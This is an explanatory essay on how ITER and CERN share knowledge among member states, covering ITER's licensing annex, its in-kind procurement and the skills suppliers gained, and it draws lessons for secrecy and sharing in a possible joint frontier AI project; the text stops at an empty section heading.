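# Open intellectual property at ITER and CERN, and what secrecy would cost a joint AI project

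## ITER, CERN and three rules for who gets the knowledge

When several states pay for one scientific project, they also have to agree on who gets the knowledge it produces. The members of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, share the project's inventions among themselves. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has to publish its results for everyone. Neither arrangement relies on withholding knowledge from members, which makes them a useful comparison for a joint project to build the most advanced AI systems. No such project exists yet, but its members might want to keep much of its knowledge secret, perhaps even from each other.

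### The two laboratories

ITER is an experiment in nuclear fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Its seven members, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006, according to Soha's *Nga mang "báu vật công nghệ" dài 33km*, a Vietnamese news report. The project aims to demonstrate that fusion power is scientifically and technologically feasible, according to an ITER press release (2026). The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnets hold a very hot gas, the plasma, away from the walls. It should run at 500 megawatts for at least 400 seconds on 50 megawatts of heating, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine, though it will not generate electricity. Construction began in 2010 with a start planned for 2018, but research will now begin in 2034, partly because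 of defective parts. In late November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the chamber's nine segments into place. The last two are due in the second quarter of 2027, and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that serve as fuel, in 2039, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026), a Polish report on the lift. Europe carries 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each. ITER says that nine-tenths of the contributions arrive as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money.

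CERN is older, and its terms are simpler. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which entered into force in September 1954, European states collaborate in fundamental nuclear research, stay out of military work and make the results generally available. The laboratory has operated the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, since 2008, and physicists there found the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN has some two dozen full member states, nearly all of them European. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote whatever it pays. The Council, CERN's governing body, resets the scale of payments every three years by a two-thirds majority. A state that joins late also owes a special contribution towards equipment that earlier members have already bought, which reduces what the others have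 to pay. A state therefore cannot save on construction costs by waiting to join until the machine is ready.

### What a joint AI project would be

In a joint frontier AI project, several states would pool money, computing power and staff to build AI at the edge of current capabilities. Brundage's essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision* sketches one version, a "CERN for AI", as a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, in which both countries and companies take part. He argues that people who are good at AI safety and security are spread across many competing organisations, and that one project with a large lead could take its time when safety requires it. He acknowledges that his definition leaves questions open, including what would induce countries and companies to join and how commercial use of the resulting inventions would work.

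Much of the value of a joint AI project would lie in its weights and its training recipe. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. The training recipe is the data, methods, settings and engineering practice needed to produce the model. A stolen copy of the weights would work as well as the original. ITER has no counterpart to the weights, since its 5,200-tonne vacuum vessel cannot be copied like a file. The designers of an AI project therefore have a reason for secrecy that ITER's founders did not have, and any lesson from ITER must hold despite that difference.

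### Three rules

Under open publication, results go to everyone, members or not. CERN comes closest to this.

Under member-only sharing, every member gets the know-how, while outsiders get none of it or get it on stricter terms. ITER, the main example here, gives all seven members a license to the intellectual property the project generates.

Under a need-to-know rule, each participant, including each member state, receives only the information its own task requires. If ITER worked this way, a member building a section of the cooling system would receive the drawings for that section and for the points where it connects to adjoining parts. It would not receive the design of the magnets a metre away, even though its taxpayers had helped pay for them.

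Real projects mix the rules because they can choose a different one for each piece of knowledge. ITER keeps its licence for members, but in mid-2026 its council praised a programme that passes technical expertise to private fusion firms, NEI Magazine reported. ITER also has technical cooperation agreements with three non-members, Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan. An AI project could likewise publish its safety research, share the training recipe with all members and let only a handful of people access the weights.

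### Secrecy towards outsiders, secrecy between members

Secrecy in a joint project varies in whom it excludes as well as in how much it withholds, though people often discuss only the amount. A project can keep knowledge from states that did not join, from its own members, or from both.

Under member-only sharing, a project keeps its know-how secret from the rest of the world but shares it with every member. In practice, a project cannot publish know-how and still keep it from some members, because members can read whatever the public can read. So a project that adopts need-to-know for some piece of knowledge has to hide that piece from outsiders too.

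The usual reason for hiding things from members is the risk of leaks. Brundage argues that if everyone in the collaboration knows every algorithmic innovation, rogue projects outside will find it easier to keep up. He therefore wants the collaboration to at least try "segmentation", dividing the secrets so that any one leaker or defector can give away only some of them. He is not sure it would work. It would strain the project's culture, and too much segmentation could make it impossible to build trust with outsiders, in which case the project might have to rely on its lead in computing power instead.

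The case for need-to-know among employees does not by itself justify need-to-know among member states. An engineer who sees only her own part of the code works under need-to-know, but her government does too only if it has no other way to get the rest, such as a seat on a technical board or a right to inspect the full documentation. A project could split its secrets finely among its staff and still give every member government the whole. Whether it should is a separate question, since governments leak and employ spies. Being denied the full knowledge also affects engineers and states differently, because an engineer gets a salary for her work, while a state joined for some other reason.

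Members can also keep secrets of their own. Even the CERN Convention, which requires publication, lets a member state withhold any information it has if it considers that sharing it would harm its security. CERN's openness covers what the laboratory produces, not everything its members already know.

### Four things that go by the name of knowledge

"Sharing the knowledge" can mean at least four different acts, depending on what there is to share.

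Published results are the easiest case. A project puts these findings into journals and data releases, and anyone who can understand them gains the knowledge.

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention without a licence for a number of years, in return for describing it publicly. Because anyone can already read the patent, sharing it gives others permission to use the invention but hardly any new information.

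Documented know-how consists of drawings, procedures, test logs and similar records, most of which never appear in a journal. ITER acquired one piece of it through a major repair. Manufacturers had left chlorine residues on the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. Together with stress from bending and welding, the residues cracked the pipes, and engineers had to replace roughly 23 kilometres of them, according to NEI Magazine. A manufacturing procedure can state the lesson in one line, and a member that receives that line can avoid the same failure and repair.

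Some of the knowledge is the skill of people who have done the work. Assembling one segment of the ITER chamber took 18 months in 2021 and 2022, according to NEI Magazine's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*, and that segment later had to be removed for repair. The segment installed last November took about 5.3 months from pre-assembly to placement, the shortest time so far, according to ITHome's Chinese report *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same steps, and some of the gain probably comes from better procedures, which can be written down. But in ITER's *Sector module lift*, Nicolas Sapet, the ITER project leader for this work, credits "the lessons learned from the experience acquired by the teams", and a speed-up this large would be hard to explain by written procedures alone.

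Skill is hard to share because it stays with the people who did the work. A consortium from China's state nuclear group led the international team that made the November lift, so the consortium's engineers now hold much of the know-how gained from it. Russia's Efremov Institute, which built switching equipment for ITER's power supply, has agreed to send specialists to France over four years to start it up. The head of Russia's ITER agency, Anatoly Krasilnikov, calls the experience priceless and wants to use it in national fusion projects, according to RusCable.ru's *АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ* (2026). He has an interest in praising the project, but the four-year commitment suggests that Russia does value the experience.

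Members do share skills, with some effort. Korea made four segments of ITER's vacuum vessel and Europe five. When Europe delivered its last one in October 2026, Marc Lachaise, director of the European agency responsible, said his teams had drawn on the Korean agency's experience with the other segments, according to Genova24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026).

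From here on, "know-how" means both the documents and the skill. The difference still matters for the choice of rule, because a project can send a document to every member in an afternoon but can spread skill only by giving people from each member some of the work to do, or by letting them work next to those who have already done it.

### Why knowledge may or may not be a reason to join

Economists distinguish public goods from club goods. Nobody can be kept from using a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is an example, since it also benefits residents who refused to help pay for it. A club good, such as a subscribers-only swimming pool, can also serve one more person with little loss to the rest until it gets crowded, but non-subscribers can be kept out.

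A membership incentive is a benefit that a state gets only by belonging to a project. Trade unions offer similar incentives to workers. The pay rise that a union negotiates often goes to everybody in the plant, so the union also offers free legal advice as a membership incentive to those who pay their dues. Contracts serve a similar purpose at ITER. When the United Kingdom left the project after Brexit, ITER continued to honour its existing contracts with British firms and laboratories but stopped signing new ones.

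Open publication turns knowledge into a public good, and member-only sharing turns it into a club good. Knowledge gives a state a reason to join a project only when members receive it and outsiders do not. If the project publishes the knowledge, a state can stay out and read the papers, and if the project withholds it even from members, a state would not get it by joining.

Six of ITER's members each pay 9.1 per cent of construction costs and, according to ITER, receive all of the scientific results and all of the generated intellectual property. If knowledge divided as neatly as money, each would get about eleven times what it pays for. If ITER published everything, outsiders would get the same knowledge for nothing, and the members would lose their advantage. If ITER shared knowledge only on a need-to-know basis, each of the six would still pay 9.1 per cent but would learn roughly what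 it could from its own 9.1 per cent of the work, and it could have learned much of that by placing similar contracts at home. Knowledge does not really divide this way, since a magnet design may be worth little without the design of the power supply, and if anything this makes the need-to-know rule worse for members.

The puzzle is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, a state that wants the results badly enough has a reason to pay even for a public good if it believes the project will fail without its money. This applies more to large contributors than to small ones. Second, states care not only about knowledge but also about contracts, jobs, a say in decisions and use of the finished machine or AI model.

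CERN must offer its members something besides its results, since the results are free and states continue to join. Chile became an associate member, a status below full membership, on 2 April 2026. Its universities could already take part in CERN experiments under a 1991 cooperation agreement, so it did not need to join for access to the physics. According to CNN Chile's *Chile es oficialmente Estado miembro asociado del Centro Europeo de Física Nuclear* (2026), the new status gives Chile a non-voting seat on the Council, lets Chilean firms bid for CERN contracts, and allows Chileans to apply for fixed-term posts.

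## ITER's licence to members: what is shared and what is kept back

ITER, unlike CERN, can offer states knowledge as a reason to join. The United States pays about 9 per cent of ITER's construction cost. *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*, a web page by US ITER, the office that manages the American share of the project, says this gives the country access to all of the technology and scientific data. That is roughly right for one kind of knowledge and one kind of use. For others, the members accepted weaker duties or none.

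ITER's sharing rules are in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union) and its Annex on Information and Intellectual Property. In the preamble, the members promise to share scientific and technological benefits "equally" for fusion research, but other benefits only "on an equitable basis", which leaves room for argument over each member's share. In the detailed clauses too, the duty to share is strong for research and weakens as the use becomes more commercial.

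### Knowledge that the project generates

Article 10 contains the general commitments. The ITER Organization, the central body in France that assembles the machine, must publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available. It may first wait a reasonable time so that inventors can apply for patents. The members must support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of what they generate and treat each other equally in doing so. Firms make most of the parts but did not sign the treaty, so each member must write matching terms into its contracts with them.

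Any member may translate, copy and publicly distribute the non-confidential information the project produces, such as reports and drawings, for non-commercial use.

The Annex has stricter rules for generated intellectual property, meaning what members, their contractors or the ITER Organization produce while carrying out the Agreement. This includes patents, as well as trade secrets and other know-how if they are written down. The side that made an invention keeps it, and national law determines whether the member, its Domestic Agency (the body that places its ITER contracts) or the contractor holds the patent. The other members get a licence, with terms that depend on what they want to use the invention for.

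For publicly sponsored fusion research, clause 4.1.2 of the Annex gives every other member and the ITER Organization an irrevocable, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence. The owner cannot favour one member over another. Each member can pass the licence on within its own territory, for example to a university laboratory.

For commercial fusion, such as a power plant meant to earn a profit, clause 4.1.3 still obliges the owner to offer a licence, but lets it charge. Each member can sub-license to its own firms. The owner's terms must be no worse than those it gives to third parties at home or abroad. If a Korean owner licensed an invention cheaply to another Korean company, it would have to offer Japan terms at least as good. The protection is weaker if the owner has no other licensees, because the clause sets no maximum price and there would be no other terms to compare.

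Members have no right to a licence for uses outside fusion. Under clause 4.1.4, the owner is only "encouraged" to make commercial arrangements with them. A firm that developed a welding method for ITER that also worked for ships could refuse to license it to any shipyard.

Inventions by ITER Organization staff belong to the organisation, even if a member state seconded the inventor. That state gets the same free licence as the other members. The licence covers "fusion research and development", with no requirement of public sponsorship. This difference from the terms for members' inventions matters more now than in 2006, when there was hardly any private fusion industry. A start-up doing research with investors' money is neither publicly sponsored nor running a power plant, so it does not clearly fit either of the two main categories for members' inventions.

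### Knowledge that firms bring with them

Firms bring their own patents and trade secrets to an ITER contract. The Annex calls these background intellectual property, which covers whatever predates the Agreement or arises outside its scope. *Safeguarding ITER inventions* (Arnoux, 2011) reports that David Campbell, who chaired ITER's Intellectual Property Board, considered background property more delicate than inventions made within the project. He explained that the project may need a company's property to maintain a component, and the company has to be able to trust the project with it.

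The company remains the owner of its intellectual property. For research use, it must share the property only if it is part of an item delivered to ITER and somebody needs it to build, operate or do research with the ITER facilities, or to repair the item. Before the tender, the ITER Council, the members' governing body, can also declare the property necessary.

For property that is not secret, such as a patent, clause 4.2.2 gives the members and the ITER Organization a free and irrevocable licence for publicly sponsored fusion research. Members can pass this licence on only to research institutes and universities.

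The Annex gives the ITER Organization stronger rights to trade secrets than it gives the members. Under clause 4.2.3, the Organization must have a free, irrevocable licence to use the secret, including in manuals and training material, for building, operating, maintaining and repairing the machine. It must keep the secret confidential and pay compensation if it misuses it. Under clause 4.2.4, the member whose supplier holds the secret must use its "best efforts" either to grant the other members a paid licence or to sell them the same item, so it can meet its obligation even if they get neither.

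| What another member wants to use | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated property, including documented secrets | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than third parties get | Encouragement only |
| Background property that is not secret | Free, irrevocable licence if ITER needs the property | Best efforts to supply the part or license the property | Encouragement only |
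| Background trade secrets | Best efforts to sell a licence or the item, if ITER needs the secret | Best efforts to supply the part or license the secret | Encouragement only |

The exception probably exists because firms would not bid without it. A company might well choose to lose a contract rather than hand its best process to seven members' research programmes. Even with the exception, Europe had trouble attracting bidders. In 2013 its Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, promised contractors ownership of everything they generated, with exclusive rights outside fusion and non-exclusive rights within it, according to Research Professional News' *Revamped finance plan to lure businesses to Iter* (2013). The agency could offer exclusivity outside fusion because the other members have no claim there.

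These rules give firms a reason to pass off new knowledge as old, since they must share a trade secret developed under an ITER contract but can mostly keep one they already had. ITER therefore requires bidders to sign and return its *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024), even if they have nothing to declare. The form discloses what a firm has but does not transfer it. According to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013), a presentation by one of ITER's legal advisers, a Domestic Agency's contractor cannot call its reports confidential after work has started. It must declare such secrets and get the ITER Organization's agreement before it wins the contract.

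European supply contracts apply these rules to individual firms. Under Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Rights Rules* (2022), a contractor cannot later claim intellectual property that it left out of its declaration unless the agency accepts its reasons for adding it late. If the contractor applies for a patent on the contract's subject within 24 months of finishing the contract, the agency treats the invention as a result of the contract unless the contractor proves that it arose independently.

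The contract also partly closes a gap in the treaty. The treaty covers know-how only if it is documented, so a firm could keep a new technique out of the licence by never writing it down. Fusion for Energy requires contractors to describe and document any confidential results, but skill that nobody can write down still falls outside the licence.

### A Korean jig and a supplier's secret

One invention from ITER shows how the tiers work. ITER's magnets need direct current, but the grid supplies alternating current, so the project needs large converters. In each converter, workers fasten thyristors (semiconductor switches for heavy currents) to a busbar, a metal bar that carries the current. This used to take three people. ITER reports that one person can do it faster with a clamping jig invented by Hyun-Kook Shin of the Korean Domestic Agency.

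The patent record *A Stack Mount Jig* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes two blocks that press against the front and back of the busbar. Each has a groove that holds a thyristor, and a clamping shaft connects the parts. Shin is one of nine inventors on the patent. Two of the others have the same names as engineers whom *Study on FSC Requirement of AC/DC Converter for ITER Superconducting Magnet* (Park, Liu and colleagues) lists as staff of Dawonsys, a Korean company. A public institute and a private firm therefore seem to have developed the jig together, which is why ITER's rules have to reach firms through their contracts.

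The jig is generated property because the inventors made it during their ITER work. China has the most obvious use for it, since Korea supplies 18 of ITER's converter systems and China supplies others, according to the Korean Institute of Power Electronics' *KO AC/DC Converter System Installation Status and Commissioning Plan at ITER Site* (2022). China can use the jig without paying royalties, and so can a public laboratory in India that wants to build a converter for its own fusion experiments. A Japanese company building a commercial fusion plant could get a sub-licence through Japan, but might have to pay. A company that makes converters for aluminium smelters has no right to a licence, even if the jig would be useful to it.

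That company might not need a licence, because patents apply only in the countries that grant them. Where the owner has no patent, anyone can build the jig from the published description. The Annex reduces such gaps by requiring a member that decides not to seek protection in a country to tell the ITER Organization, which can then apply for the patent there.

Besides the patent, the inventors may have drawings, settings and notes on what went wrong. If these are confidential, they also count as generated property, and the other members can ask for them on the same terms. This material could save a member that wants to assemble dozens of converters more time than the patent would.

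The terms would be different for a trade secret inside the converter. Choi, Oh and colleagues report in *Current Sharing for the Multi-parallel Configuration of High Power Thyristors* that an early Korean prototype used a clamp bought from the engineering company ABB to hold its thyristors together. Suppose, for illustration, that the finished converters contained a clamp from some outside supplier, and that it held its pressure for decades because of a heat treatment the supplier had always kept secret.

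The licence to the jig would not change, and China could still use it free of charge. The ITER Organization could also use, free of charge, whatever part of the secret it needed to keep the converters running. But the Indian laboratory would have to buy the clamps or pay for a licence, and the supplier could refuse both despite Korea's best efforts. The laboratory would have been better off if the supplier had patented the treatment, because a patent that ITER needed would come with a free licence for public research. Suppliers that hope to sell parts to fusion laboratories therefore have a reason to prefer secrecy to patents.

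If the heat treatment only made the clamp cheaper, and ITER could run and repair the converters without knowing about it, the supplier would not have to share it even with the ITER Organization. If Korean engineers improved the clamp during the ITER contract and wrote down how, the improvement would be generated property and free to all members for research. The Indian laboratory could then have a free licence to use the improvement but still have to buy the clamp.

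### Limits that apply to every licence

Under Article 20 of the ITER Agreement, members may use what they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to a third party for making nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose. These restrictions hardly limit a civilian fusion programme.

The exemption for export controls is more important. The same article does not require any member to transfer material, equipment or technology against its own export laws. Each member writes those laws itself, so it can in effect narrow its duty to share without asking the other six members. A laboratory might then hold a licence to an invention but not receive the drawings for it.

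Under clause 4.3 of the Annex, members may license generated property to firms in non-member countries only under rules that the ITER Council adopts unanimously, so any one member can block rules it considers too generous. When ITER began opening up to private firms in 2024, the research-policy news service Science|Business reported that companies based wholly in Britain, which had chosen to stay outside ITER, would not receive all of ITER's knowledge.

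The licences do not end when a member leaves. Any member except Europe, the host, can give notice to withdraw once the Agreement has been in force for ten years. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost. Under clause 9.2 of the Annex, it keeps the licences it already holds, and the other members keep theirs to its inventions, but it has no claim to what they invent after it leaves. A state can therefore join knowing that it will keep what it receives, and if it later leaves, it loses only access to new knowledge. That loss may be enough to keep a member in while the project is still producing important inventions, but it may not be towards the project's end.

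Members also cannot use the licences to punish each other. ITER's rules do not allow any member to be expelled, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, a Romanian report on Russia's continued membership. The European Union has excluded Russian public institutions from its own research programmes, yet Russia still takes part in ITER with the same rights as before. But the Russian institute that will help start up ITER's power supply told RusCable.ru that sanctions had made negotiating the agreement difficult and slow.

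### Getting hold of the documents

Members have to notify each other of the intellectual property they generate, because a licence is of little use to a member that does not know what exists or cannot get the documents. The project keeps a database for this purpose. According to *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016), Domestic Agencies and contractors enter their background and generated property there, along with publications and licences. Other members can see from the entries what is available and then arrange a licence.

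The database filled slowly. It held 33 records when ITER described the Korean jig, roughly a decade after the members signed the Agreement. ITER said the pace was picking up, and at a meeting in 2018 the members' specialists welcomed significant advances in reporting. But *Modernizing processes and practices* (Boeva, 2018) said it was still unclear how people on a tight schedule would make sure to record, assess and pass on what they had learned. Korea's agency had tried to help by training its staff and suppliers, and its host institute paid inventors a reward. Without a reward, an engineer who has just solved a problem gains little from spending an afternoon on a declaration that mainly benefits other countries.

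Private firms had more trouble getting information from ITER than the members' own laboratories did. In late 2023 the ITER Council asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies to engage with private firms, and in May 2024 more than 30 companies attended a workshop at the site in France. ITER reported that many wanted a fuller public list of its research documents and an official channel for requests, because they feared spending money on tests that ITER had already done. "It has been challenging to get a hold of information from ITER," said David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a spin-off from Britain's atomic energy authority. He had got some information through scientists he knew personally. Science|Business reported that some in the private sector doubted there was much to learn from ITER.

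There were two main obstacles to releasing ITER's documents. The first was legal, since many documents contain background intellectual property that does not belong to ITER, and someone has to check them before release. The second was the number of documents. ITER estimated that there were more than a million related to the project, and it still had to catalogue them properly in a central database.

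In November 2024 ITER set up the *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*, through which a company based in a member country can request technical documents. Staff check each document for export restrictions and other people's intellectual property, and the company signs a user agreement. By April 2026 ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents through the project. That is about 1 per cent of the estimated one million, but the percentage is a poor measure of success because no company needs every document and many are presumably routine.

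Companies can now also work with researchers in ITER's international physics groups. Until 2025, only public research centres could take part in the groups' long-term work, and staff from private firms could at most attend single meetings by invitation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American firm, joined the groups in 2025. *China's ENN joins the ITPEA physics activities* (Loarte, 2026) reports that ENN, a Chinese firm, followed in April 2026, with its staff taking part on the same basis as those from public research institutes.

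Member governments still control much of the access. Alain Bécoulet of ITER said that a company should have a member's nomination because ITER wants the Domestic Agencies to be involved, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026). *Accessing ITER Information* describes the American procedure. It is a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution. The laboratory shares information only with American entities, and only if the information originated in the American part of the project, which is one-eleventh of the whole. It does not share drafts or declared background property, and a company that wants export-controlled material must first sign a transfer agreement. The laboratory forwards requests for other members' information to the ITER Organization.

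The guide counts any company licensed to do business in the United States as American. A foreign firm may therefore be able to qualify by setting up an American branch, which makes the line between members and outsiders less clear than it sounds. This possibility would also explain why the report on Britain referred to companies based "wholly" there.

ITER has opened some knowledge to everyone. It is publishing a handbook on the machine's design and the lessons learned from it. In late 2025 it also released open-source tools for modelling fusion experiments and an open-source simulator for the system that controls the plasma. ITER hopes both will become worldwide standards, and outside programmers can now help improve them. The members gave up an exclusive advantage in return for software that more people will test and maintain.

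Background property caused difficulties here as well. Hoenen points out in *Open sourcing IMAS* that the modelling tools rely on software developed within the members. ITER explained that it could first release the software it wholly owned, but needed the other owners' consent to release the rest. A project that might want to publish its work later would do well to obtain that consent when it signs its contracts.

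### Does one-eleventh buy everything?

The American slogan is one of several versions of the same claim. A presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) stated that the seven members share "all intellectual property". ITER limits the promise to *generated* intellectual property, which is closer to the treaty because suppliers keep their background property and the members often have to pay for it.

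The scientific results are a weaker reason to join than the claim suggests, because outsiders will be able to read them too. But members may get them earlier, and US ITER also mentions the right to propose and conduct experiments on the machine.

Membership makes the clearest difference for generated property. A public fusion laboratory in a member country can use the written inventions of all seven members free of charge, while a laboratory in a non-member country has no such right. The legal terms come close to the slogan, subject to export controls. In practice, sharing has lagged behind those terms because members first have to find the inventions.

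The bargain is less attractive for a company that wants to sell fusion reactors. It may have to pay for the licence and will probably have to buy some components from the original suppliers. Its competitors in the other six members can license the same inventions. Membership therefore gives it an advantage only over companies outside the project, and many of its strongest competitors are likely to be inside, since China, the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea are all members.

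The licence also explains Europe's membership less well than the other members'. Each of the others gets access to about eleven times what it pays for, while Europe gets only 2.2 times because it pays five-elevenths of the construction cost for the same licence. The treaty doesn't grant a larger licence for a larger payment, so Europe must also have other reasons for paying five times as much, such as hosting the machine and the work of building nearly half of it.

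## ITER's in-kind procurement: learning by making the parts

Most of what Europe pays for ITER goes to European firms. The other members also spend most of their share at home, because they contribute mainly by building parts of the machine. Their engineers learn things from this work that they could not get through the licence, which covers only documented know-how.

### From allocation to delivery

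The members divided up the machine while they were negotiating the ITER Agreement. Europe took five-elevenths of the agreed value, and each of the other members took one-eleventh. They pay a tenth of their contributions in cash, for the ITER Organization's budget, and provide the rest in kind, as parts and buildings. According to *Manufacturing*, a page on ITER's website, the purpose is to give every member direct industrial experience in key fusion technologies, so that each is ready to build a demonstration reactor afterwards. The members based the division on what each wanted to make and could make. For example, India and the United States share the cooling water systems, while China, Europe, Korea and Russia share the blanket, which lines the inside of the chamber.

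To divide the work fairly, the negotiators had to compare the value of a magnet made in Japan with that of a pump made in India, although wages and exchange rates differ and keep changing. They used an accounting currency called the ITER Unit of Account, worth what 1,000 US dollars could buy in January 1989. Each package of work has a value in these units, and the member that delivers it gets that much credit, whatever it spent. A member with lower production costs can therefore meet its share for less money, while a member whose supplier runs over budget must cover the excess itself.

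The ITER Organization, which is responsible for the overall design, signs a procurement arrangement for each package with a member's Domestic Agency, setting out the technical requirements and quality checks. The agency then invites bids under its own country's rules and pays the winning firms. The agencies have awarded more than 3,300 contracts under the roughly 140 arrangements. Japan's agency signed 800 contracts for its 13 arrangements, while China's signed just over 85 for its 14. Fewer organisations in China have therefore probably gained experience of making the parts, unless the contractors passed much of the work on to subcontractors.

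Before production starts, reviewers go over the design in several stages and check that the factory is ready. The finished part has to pass tests at the factory and again at the site in France.

A firm learns more when the procurement arrangement leaves more for it to work out. China builds the magnet feeders, which bring current and coolant to the magnets, from finished drawings. For the superconducting wire, ITER specified the required performance but let each supplier choose its own design and manufacturing process, so suppliers had to learn design as well as production.

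### The magnets

ITER's magnets use superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance when cold enough. The coils with the strongest fields use niobium-tin, a brittle, strain-sensitive compound that suppliers draw into thin strands. For the toroidal field coils, which surround the plasma chamber, other firms twist 900 superconducting strands and 522 copper ones into a cable. They then weld steel tubes into a jacket up to 760 metres long, pull the cable through it, and send the finished conductor to a coil factory.

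Devred, Backbier and colleagues, in *Challenges and Status of ITER Conductor Production*, set out who was responsible for each step:

| Coils | Who supplied the conductor | Who made the coils |
|---|---|---|
| 18 toroidal field coils | China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia, United States | Europe, Japan |
| Central solenoid, a stack of 6 modules | Japan | United States |
| 6 poloidal field coils | China for four, Russia and Europe jointly for two | Russia for one, Europe for the rest |
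| 9 pairs of correction coils | China | China |

Europe's share of the poloidal field coils included one that was made in China.

World production of niobium-tin had to rise from 15 tonnes a year to 100 to supply ITER's toroidal field coils, according to Cold Facts' *ITER superconductor production nears completion* (2015). Eight suppliers qualified. Five were established firms in Europe, Japan and the United States, and the governments of Russia, Korea and China set up the other three to meet their ITER obligations. Several years into production, Arnaud Devred, who ran the conductor programme, said in ITER's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting* that the three newcomers were ready to enter the commercial market.

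Devred had an interest in calling his programme a success, but the new firms did deliver wire that passed the same tests as everyone else's. If their governments had paid for wire factories without joining ITER, the firms would have had to find buyers in a world market of 15 tonnes a year. ITER gave them a large order, a specification and independent laboratories to check the results.

Production records give examples of what the suppliers learned. *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production* (Vostner, Jewell and Pong, 2017) covers more than 500 tonnes of strand. One supplier had reduced its wire breakages to a low level, but they suddenly jumped and stayed high for about 200 billets, the metal blanks from which a factory draws the wire. The supplier had not changed its process, and the main cause turned out to be a new layout of the workshop floor. At another supplier, the yield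 kept rising although the billets stayed the same, because experienced staff wasted less metal when "pointing" the wire (narrowing its end to fit through the next die).

The supplier did not know that moving equipment would matter, so no licence could have included the lesson about the workshop in advance. Somebody has now written it down, so other wire makers can read it. But pointing a wire with little waste is a skill that a newcomer still has to practise after reading about it.

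Jacketing caused a separate problem. As a winch pulled the cable through its steel jacket, the front end rotated, sometimes as many as 130 times, which loosened the cable's twist. An American firm developed a sensor to count the turns, and the Japanese agency confirmed the effect with laser measurements of finished conductor. In this case, members did learn from each other's work. From 2008, ITER, the agencies and their suppliers also met twice a year to compare experience.

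But ITER did not share everything with everyone. Devred and colleagues report that the database for monitoring production kept each supplier's data strictly confidential. Vostner and colleagues identify suppliers in their results only by letter, so readers cannot tell which supplier caused the breakages. ITER thus applied something close to a need-to-know rule to suppliers' production data, although the project licenses its inventions to all members. The suppliers are competitors, and some might have reported their failures less fully if rivals could see them.

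A firm that makes one part also learns little about making the others. China, Korea, Russia and the United States all supplied conductor for the toroidal field coils, but only Europe and Japan learned to make the coils. Korea hired Europe's supplier for the jacketing instead of setting up its own line, so its firms missed that step too. India had no part in the magnets. If one of these countries wanted to build its own reactor, the licence would give it the documents for the missing steps, but its firms would still have to acquire the skill or buy the parts abroad.

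Knowledge of how the parts fit together builds up mostly among the ITER Organization's own staff. They come from all seven members, but in May 2011 Europeans held 310 of the 475 posts (Varandas 2012, *Main aspects and lessons from the ITER project governance*).

### Know-how or contracts?

ITER now presents industrial experience as the purpose of the in-kind system. Organisations often find good reasons for old compromises afterwards, so this may not be what the negotiators wanted at the time.

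*The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021) uses the project's archives to reconstruct the early negotiations between the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community. In 1989 the four set up a working group to decide, among other things, how to divide the work. One option was a strong central team that would buy parts from the best bidder anywhere. The Europeans had done this for JET, their joint fusion machine in England, and considered it more efficient. Others disliked cross-border competitive tendering and wanted to send less cash abroad. As a compromise, the group proposed that the project's director would suggest packages of work and each party would carry out its own, with no money crossing borders.

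Keeping the money at home was therefore an important motive from the start. Carlos Varandas, who spent twenty years in the European delegations to ITER, gives three reasons for the in-kind system: members wanted to spend their money mainly on their own territory, they wanted their industries to gain expertise, and those with cheaper industry did not want to pay European and Japanese prices. Patrick McCray, a historian of technology, puts even more weight on politics. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (McCray, 2014) describes ITER's origins in terms of both money and politics, and borrows the word "technopolitics" for the use of technology to pursue political goals.

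According to Varandas, almost all members chose to contribute in every area of the project, and this raised the cost. A wish to keep money at home does not explain that choice, because each member could have made a few complete components worth one-eleventh of the total. Its firms would have had just as much work, with fewer interfaces between parts from different countries. Åberg says several members often make the same component so that knowledge spreads. She counts knowledge for all participants among the project's main aims, and notes that the parties' research institutes wanted the work to stay close to their national programmes. Michel Claessens, ITER's former head of communications, calls the project a "diplomatic technology" in his history of it, and examines expertise as part of that theme.

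Some members may have spread their work widely to please more of their own firms, in which case they were again bargaining over contracts rather than know-how. Åberg's study also covers mainly the years up to 2001, before China, Korea and India joined and the present shares existed. Still, the evidence fits a mix of motives. Members chose to pay in parts because they wanted to keep their money at home, and their wish for know-how helped decide which parts they asked for. They accepted a more expensive machine in return for the domestic spending and the know-how.

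### What divided manufacture costs

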